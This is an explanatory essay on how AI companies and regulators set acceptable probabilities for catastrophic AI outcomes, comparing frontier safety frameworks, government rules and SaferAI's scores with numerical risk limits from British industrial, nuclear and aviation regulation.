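# How organizations set acceptable probabilities for catastrophic AI outcomes

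## What is a risk tolerance, and how does it differ from a risk estimate?

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a person or an organization will accept. Engineers and regulators have long used the idea in industries where an accident can kill many people, and researchers now apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The companies that build these systems publish policies on severe risks, known as frontier safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks typically cover a narrow set of severe, irreversible risks. Help with biological weapons is a standard example. Anyone who releases a model while such a risk exists accepts some probability that the harm will happen, even if nobody at the company picked a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a developer that promises to bring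 risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level still operates with a tolerance.

In an invented example, two executives must decide whether to release a model. Their safety team estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use it to kill more than 10,000 people in the coming year, and both executives believe the estimate. One wants to release the model because it will speed up medical research, which she thinks is worth the risk. The other refuses because he thinks no company may impose a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death on people who never agreed to it. Another month of testing would not resolve their disagreement, which is about whether the risk is acceptable, something no test can measure.

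The 1 in 1,000 figure is a risk estimate, a factual claim about how likely a given harm is, and it may be wrong. The highest probability each executive would accept is a risk tolerance, which is a value judgment. If both executives had set their tolerance at 1 in 10,000, but one had estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, their argument might have sounded much the same, but better evidence could have ended it.

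Real disputes mix risk estimates with risk tolerances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI development has no fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and hold back their models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. They disagree mostly about estimates. But Amodei also appeals to the benefits of AI and to the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and how much risk those considerations justify is a question of tolerance. Amodei's argument also implies that an estimate applies only to a particular plan with particular safeguards, so nobody can compare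 a probability of AI catastrophe with a limit until someone specifies what the developers will do.

### Limits on risk, capability and compute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. It defines a risk threshold as a tolerance written as a limit on that likelihood and severity. Safety standards call a risk threshold a risk acceptance criterion. Later work draws on the paper's definitions.

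A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers added safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Neither this threshold nor the policy's definition of catastrophic risk includes a probability.

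A compute threshold is a cruder measure that applies extra duties to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations. Developers can calculate the figure before training starts, which makes the threshold attractive, but the number of operations needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 and would not have covered them. Kaplan also discusses a newer proxy, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. A limit on loss alone would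 leave out gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a company can use a risk threshold. It can apply the threshold directly, by estimating the risk of releasing a model and releasing it only if the estimate falls below the threshold. Or it can use the threshold to set capability thresholds, which serve as proxies for risk, and then decide each release by testing the model's capabilities. They recommend relying mainly on the second, indirect use for now. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to decide a release on their own.

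To illustrate the indirect use with invented numbers, suppose a company will let its model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Its analysts believe that 20 groups attempt one each year, and that each has a 1 in a million chance of success without AI. If the model raises each group's chance to *p*, the added risk is about 20 × (*p* − 0.000001), which stays within the limit as long as *p* is no more than 6 in a million. The company should therefore set the capability threshold at the point where the model makes an attacker six times as likely to succeed, and it needs a test that can detect that much help. If the analysts are wrong and 200 groups try each year, the same tolerance puts the threshold at one and a half times as likely.

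A capability threshold therefore combines a risk tolerance with guesses about the world, and a reader who sees only the threshold cannot separate them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes the related criticism that capability-based criteria often neglect outside conditions, such as the threat landscape, that affect how much risk a capability creates.

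### Whole risk or added risk

The limit in that example applied to the risk the model adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation. Absolute risk is the total risk the system poses with its safeguards in place.

Marginal risk is appealing largely because it is generally easier to measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts first estimate each step of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then estimate the steps again with the models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. This method does not apply as well to loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A world without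 AI has no such risk, so the marginal risk measured against that baseline is the whole risk.

Whether a model stays within a limit on added risk depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose a company limits added risk to 0.1 percentage points, and each new model adds 0.05 points to the risk from the one before. Every model passes when measured against its predecessor, but after twenty releases the total risk has grown by one percentage point, ten times the limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines the dangers of a shift toward baselines that include the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use.

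The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly that the concept is an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It imagines a virology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Carelessness at other laboratories would not change that 1%. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to bring its own models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Both positions have some merit. A marginal figure measures the difference a company's own choice makes, which is what the company needs to know when choosing. But the public is exposed to the total risk, so a tolerance meant to protect the public has to apply to that total somewhere, even if no single company can enforce it.

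### What a complete limit contains

"At most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe" sounds precise, but two people could agree to it and mean risks that differ a hundredfold. On the account that Koessler and colleagues give, whoever writes a limit has several blanks to fill in:

- The harm and its severity, for example deaths above some number or economic damage above some sum.
- The period over which the probability runs.
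- The territory: one country, or the world.
- Which causes count. A limit might cover only what customers do with the model, or also what thieves do with a stolen copy, or what the model does unprompted. It also has to say how large a part the model must play before a harm counts as its doing.
- The baseline, if the limit is on marginal risk.
- The unit: per year, per model, or per decision.

A limit that covers harms of different sizes needs to set a maximum probability for each level of severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes limits of the form "X% chance of Y harm", where X should fall as Y grows. For example, an organization might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. Capping the product of probability and severity would be simpler, but it would treat a 1 in 10,000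 chance of a million deaths as equal to the certain loss of 100 people. People will disagree about whether they are equal, and an organization has to choose an answer when it writes its limit.

Leaving out the unit does more damage than leaving out any other part of a risk tolerance, because risk accumulates when an activity is repeated. If an activity has a probability *p* of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* times is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *n* times *p* while the result is small.

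| Limit | Chance over one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| 0.1% per release, twelve releases a year | about 1.2% | about 11% |
| 1% per month (the imagined virology laboratory) | about 11% | about 70% |

A limit of "0.1% per release" is ten times as lax as "1 in 10,000 per year" if a company releases one model a year, and about 120 times as lax if it releases one a month. To stay within the yearly limit, a company that releases monthly would have to hold each release to roughly 1 in 120,000. The monthly figures assume that each release adds an independent chance of disaster. If all twelve models share a hidden flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the yearly chance could be as low as 0.1%. It cannot exceed twelve times the chance for one release, so multiplying by twelve is the safe way to convert.

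Risks from different companies add up in the same way. If ten developers each keep their risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, the public faces a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Older industries state risk in units that suit them, such as per flight-hour in American aviation rules and per plant-year in British nuclear rules, but AI has no agreed unit.

### The value judgments inside the number

Even when everything else in a risk tolerance has been specified, someone still has to choose the level of risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in that choice, and facts alone can't settle any of them.

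One way to set a risk tolerance is to weigh harm against benefit. The executive who wanted to release was making this trade-off, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon can reasonably accept more risk than someone who expects it to improve advertising. Caputo and colleagues want risk managers to consider benefits alongside risks, but concede that benefits are still too hard to estimate for this to work well. Better estimates would still not settle how much risk is acceptable, because the people who benefit and the people who are harmed may be different.

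Safeguards also cost money, delay useful products and sometimes block legitimate users. Tolerating a risk is hard to defend if a month's delay would cut it tenfold, but many people would tolerate the higher risk if the same cut took ten years. Safety engineers apply this reasoning in a rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires reducing a risk until the burden of the next step would far outweigh its benefit.

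An organization also has to decide how cautious to be when the estimate is uncertain. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and two equally credible analyses put the risk at 1 in a million and 1 in 600, the average is about 1 in 1,200, which is within the limit. But a decision-maker who wants to be safe even if the higher estimate is right will conclude that the model fails. A common way to allow for uncertainty is a safety margin, a gap that the company must leave between its estimate and the limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to account for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit the margin.

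### Why rare catastrophes are harder

A ladder company can estimate the risk of falls by counting past ones, but the worst AI outcomes have no accident record, and a short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Ten such years would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true probability as high as 26% a year. Showing from experience alone that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Analysts instead have to build the estimate from parts, by mapping the causal path from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood along it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this risk modeling. Caputo and colleagues expect small AI-assisted cyberattacks to come before large ones, and since people already report cyber incidents, analysts will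 have something to check their models against, whereas loss of control has no comparable history.

Irreversibility affects the risk tolerance as well as the estimate. When a bridge collapses, engineers find out why and revise the design code, so they can correct a limit that was too lax after terrible but limited harm. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance to correct the limit and nobody to compensate. Koessler and colleagues therefore favor a larger safety margin where the harm cannot be undone.

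The people at risk from AI also get no say in how much risk is acceptable. A mountaineer who accepts a high chance of death accepts it for herself, but a company that releases a powerful model collects the revenue while exposing people who never use the model and may gain nothing from it. An executive can be sincere about his own tolerance and still have no obvious standing to apply it to everyone else. In mid-2025, Caputo and colleagues called who sets the levels "an important political question" and said governments had so far left it to the AI companies by not regulating.

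## Who sets limits on catastrophic AI risk today?

The companies that build frontier models still decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk to accept. Governments now require some of them to publish how they decide, but no American or European rule sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most companies describe their limits in words such as "acceptable" or "severe" rather than as probabilities. Anthropic, which documents its procedure in more detail than its competitors do, normally leaves the final decision to its chief executive and one other employee.

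### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Every three to six months, the company's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticize the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for training or release go ahead. The board of directors learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its public mission.

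Both the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report, but only if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. The marginal-risk argument is that AI is imposing a high risk on the world, but that competitors' models would impose much of it anyway. The policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he would judge whether this argument plays a "major role" in a given report, even though he is one of the two people whose decision would go to the vote. An officer who wanted to avoid the vote could present the comparison with competitors as background, but he might be caught, since at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

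Under the policy, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its model is safe. For known chemical and biological weapons, it should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic does not quantify "strong" or "significantly", so a reader cannot tell whether doubling a 1 in 100,000 chance would be too much. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but says it cannot follow it unconditionally on its own. It promises to delay its work to meet the standard if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. If its competitors can all make strong safety arguments for such models, it promises to match their precautions, delaying its work if necessary.

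Anthropic also does not fix its risk tolerance in advance. Each Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits of the models justify their risks, so the two decision-makers can accept more risk whenever they expect more benefit. One of them, chief executive Amodei, writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He does not give a probability for either statement.

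The policy contains some numbers, but they measure capability. A model crosses one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company can also declare the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. The word "expects" leaves a lot to judgment. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing this on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view that its newest model did not meet the threshold.

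Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports quantify risk, but the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August rate that risk in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

Outsiders can criticize these judgments but not overrule them. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the reviewer. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and may publish its disagreements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked from a private version of the August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning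 threshold.

The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

### OpenAI

OpenAI sets out its own policy on severe risks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts any remaining risk, and the board may reverse the decision.

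The company's own policy defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal document defines it as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet the legal definition but fall far short of the company's. Neither definition includes a probability, so neither is a risk threshold.

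OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to setting a limit on catastrophic risk. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the risk left after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", the company does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk further. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. But the passages on accepting risk don't specify what level is acceptable, so an outsider who obtained OpenAI's estimates would have nothing to compare them with.

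In practice, OpenAI relies on tiers of capability. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier when it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, so the two companies measure added risk from different years. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, it has sometimes treated the model as having done so. This provides a safety margin, but nobody outside the company can say how large it is. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the company's policy also generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

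OpenAI also decides when a model has reached its thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the policy that contains the threshold. Although the revision need not weaken the policy, and OpenAI did put its own model in the top category, the same company wrote the threshold, applied it and could amend it.

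### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies published less about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management organization SaferAI, compared twelve companies' frameworks as of 2025. Most of the frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. More than half of the companies documented no senior executive responsible for risk.

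Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, which mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the company did not define "heightened" or "severe". It declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds exploratory. This is more candid than setting a vague criterion, but it leaves out one of the risks that people most want a limit on.

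Meta started from outcomes instead. It listed the catastrophes it meant to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale automated fraud, and the scenarios in which a model might contribute to them. It promised to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios and Meta's safeguards failed. The promise would not apply if a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, so it limits only the risk that Meta's model would add to the risk from the rest of the industry.

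xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a figure in 2025 for harm from misuse: more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Like OpenAI's figures, it describes the size of the harm and leaves out the probability. The SaferAI researchers found no equivalent for loss of control. xAI also wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company free not to.

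### What governments require

A public authority can set a tolerance itself, ask each company to set one, or only define which harms count. The main instruments so far take one of the last two approaches.

| Instrument | Legal force | Effect on risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Each company sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria |
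| California's SB 53 (2025) | Law, with fines | Defines which harms count; each large developer publishes and follows its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Law, taking effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Advocates steps like placing outside evaluators inside companies |

Most of today's frameworks go back to the summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024. The companies that signed its commitments agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to seek input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they set the thresholds. By the end of 2025, twelve signatories had published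 frameworks and six had not.

The EU Code goes into more detail. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers, describe how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify the choice to the European Commission's AI Office. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. OpenAI, for example, wrote three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. For harmful manipulation, which the Code also covers, OpenAI described its approach as exploratory and preferred to rely on monitoring after release. The Code makes companies reveal more of their reasoning, and officials can challenge reasoning they find poor, but they have no European figure for judging whether a company's tolerance is too high.

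California's law covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies which harms a company must consider, but it does not distinguish between a hypothetical company that would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident each year and one that would accept 1 in 10 million. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. This also discourages precision, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. The SaferAI researchers note that it is also legally unclear what would count as a violation.

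New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill put no number on "unreasonable," so courts would have had to interpret it, and their rulings would gradually have created a public standard for how much risk is tolerable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban.

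The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his own proposal, in which outside experts called embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the evaluators would verify a company's safety practices and risk controls. They might find that a company had exceeded its own risk limit, but the company would still set that limit itself.

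### How twelve frameworks scored

The SaferAI evaluation, dated December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of what companies have promised. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covers whether the company has defined a risk tolerance in words for each kind of risk, expressed it as severity combined with probability, and sought outside guidance in choosing it.

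| Company | Setting a risk tolerance | All risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | below 10% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | below 10% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | below 10% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | below 10% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | below 10% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 13% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | below 10% | 11% | 16% |
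| Magic | below 10% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | below 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | below 10% | 5% | 8% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, largely because of its governance and safeguards, but it scored below 10% for setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest in that category because it named the outcomes it wanted to prevent, which earned it 75% on the criterion for stating a tolerance in words. Meta had not disclosed what probability of catastrophe it would accept, and it scored only 10% on the criterion for stating one. It received that 10% for expressing hope that people would learn to quantify risks.

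No company scored above 10% on the probability criterion, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance. The second result is more damning because companies can reasonably say they don't yet know how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they don't need to know that to ask other people how much risk they would accept or to explain how they chose their own limits. The signatories had agreed in Seoul to give that explanation.

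The scores should be read with some caution. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company would score well for a well-written document it ignored and badly for a thin one, even if its practices were careful. They checked whether each commitment was present but did not judge its quality. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational and comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the evaluators. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of third-placed G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which used a broader set of indicators, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

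These problems make the ranking uncertain, especially where two companies are only a few points apart. They barely affect the finding that no company had published a maximum probability, which anyone can check by searching the documents. Anthropic's rewritten policy does not contain one either.

### Should companies or public bodies decide?

One reason to let the companies decide is that they know the most. A developer sees test results and unreleased models that no regulator sees, and METR could check Anthropic's August assessment only because Anthropic gave it extensive private data. Even Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so a legislature that tried to write those details into law would probably get them wrong.

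Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Amodei (2026) argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress may need to pass a law. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and revised its AI-research threshold in two of them after finding problems with the wording. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

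But five versions in under five months also show how easily a company can change a limit meant to restrain it, and the company has money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for slower development in September, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere, and Amodei (2026) accepts part of it, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse.

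Amodei answers that companies can also race to the top. He tells recruits who choose Anthropic over other employers to let those employers know which safety practice decided it, and says the employers then almost always become more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but it is an anecdote from an interested party, and such pressure works best for practices that recruits can see. No employer has published its tolerance for catastrophe, so recruits cannot compare employers on it.

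Companies sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's executives can end the pause when they choose.

Companies' knowledge and speed are good reasons to let them estimate the risks, but much weaker reasons to let them choose the risk tolerance. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a dam is to fail, but that gives the engineer no special authority to decide how much risk of drowning the people downstream should have to live with. Tolerances also change more slowly than estimates. A new model can make last month's estimate obsolete, but it doesn't change how bad it would be to kill 10,000 people, so a legislature could set a limit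 once and leave the methods to specialists. The main complication is that people's tolerance may change as the technology becomes more useful, so somebody will have to keep revising the limit.

Capability thresholds make it harder to divide the work this way. If a public body approved a company's thresholds without seeing the guesses about attackers and safeguards they were based on, it would not know what risk it had approved. It would have to state its own limit as a probability of harm or require the company to disclose those guesses.

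Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may tolerate more risk than its citizens would. A government also has authority only within its own borders, but a pandemic can spread beyond them, so even a democratically set American limit would expose people in Kenya and Indonesia to a risk they had no vote on. These problems are reasons to want international agreement, but they do little to support letting companies decide, since a company's executives answer to even fewer of the people at risk.

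By the end of November 2026, the heads of two leading companies were asking governments to take over part of the decision about how much risk is acceptable. According to Deutscher, Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a model or starts using one internally, with oversight by a federal agency or a licensed auditor. He also wants the government to block new models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on the same day that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. These proposals would let an outside body, rather than the company, decide what counts as "sufficient". That body would set a risk tolerance each time it approved or blocked a model, even if it never stated a number.

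## How did regulators of dangerous industries arrive at their numbers?

No AI company has published a maximum probability of catastrophe, but regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors, aircraft and rockets have used numerical limits for decades. Most started from a risk people already faced, such as dying at work or in an accident, and set the limit at some fraction of it. They chose the fraction by judgment, often settling on one that engineers could meet and measure.

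| Regime | Limit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| British industry, risk to one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year at most; below 1 in a million, little further action | The death rate in the riskiest ordinary jobs |
| British industry, large accidents | 50 or more deaths no more than once in 5,000 years | The risk that ministers tolerated at Canvey Island |
| Netherlands, large accidents | *N* or more deaths at no more than 0.001/*N*² a year | Ten deaths once in 100,000 years |
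| US nuclear power | 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents, and from cancer | Ordinary death rates |
| Airliners | 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure condition | The historical accident rate |
| US rocket launches | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties per launch | Earlier limits on three separate hazards |

### Britain: how much risk one person may bear

Britain's numbers came out of a planning dispute. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power, which he thought should be based on public opinion. HSE issued a first version in 1988 and published all the comments it received. After a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, examined the reasoning,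 HSE published a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

HSE deliberately distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an acceptable one. People who find a risk acceptable are prepared to take it more or less as it is, while those who tolerate it live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and still want it reduced where possible. This distinction gives three bands. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases, and usually asks for nothing more when a risk is broadly acceptable. In between, a company may run a risk only after making it as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP rule).

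HSE based the upper boundary for workers on the risks they already faced. It set the limit at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. People demand much more protection from risks that others impose on them, so HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large plant. That happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower boundary, HSE chose 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, because a risk that small doesn't worry people or change how they behave.

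Only the first of these steps rests on a measurement, which shows the risk workers put up with for their wages and may not show what they thought was right. The factor of ten is a round number. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could broadly achieve it. The benchmark might well have been laxer if reactors had been harder to make safe.

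HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the three bands to all the work hazards that HSE regulates. A 1999 draft drew more than 150 responses, most of them favorable, and nobody identified an area where the proposed limits would cause difficulty. The responses may overstate public support for the limits, which were perhaps easy to agree to because, in HSE's words, they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

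Because most risks already fall under the upper limit, ALARP often determines which further safety measures a company must take. In an invented example, a chemical company could halve the chance of an accident that would kill 50 people, from 1 in 5,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. On average, this would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.1 deaths over the plant's remaining 20 years. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the EU's maritime agency, valued preventing one death at about $7 million, so the improvement would be worth about $700,000. If it cost $1 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company has to pay unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the benefit, and $1 million probably isn't.

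HSE wrote in 1992 that the multiplier used to judge whether a disproportion is gross should rise with the level of risk. The courts had never defined the multiplier, it said, and neither the regulator nor industry had asked them to, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. In practice, inspectors first check whether a company follows recognized good practice, which they expect whatever the estimated risk.

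HSE describes the design as a mixture of three principles. The upper limit is for fairness, because everyone has a right to some minimum protection, even if exposing a few people to great danger would benefit many others. The ALARP test weighs costs against benefits. Good practice supplies a technical standard that inspectors can check without calculating a probability. Relying only on costs and benefits would leave no upper limit, while relying only on the best available technology might require a furniture factory to install the air-cleaning equipment of a medicine factory.

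### Canvey Island and the limit of 50 deaths

A limit on the risk to each person does not control the risk of a disaster. Suppose a company wants to build a supermarket near a chemical plant. Each shopper spends only about an hour a week there, so the risk to each is tiny, but the building is full all day, so an explosion would kill many people at once. Regulators call the risk to each person individual risk and the risk of many deaths at once societal risk.

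Britain's limit on societal risk goes back to Canvey Island, on the Thames, where industrial installations were clustered near a large population. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, HSE commissioned a study of the area after a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery. The first report came out in 1978. After safety improvements, analysts put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

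The ministers were deciding about existing plants, which would have been expensive to close. HSE then used their decision as a benchmark for the rest of the country and checked the figure against two other risks. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year, and the predicted chance of an air crash killing 500 or more people in Britain was also about 1 in 1,000. From these rough comparisons, HSE concluded that people would tolerate a chance of a major disaster of at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and would want it reduced to 1 in 5,000 if possible.

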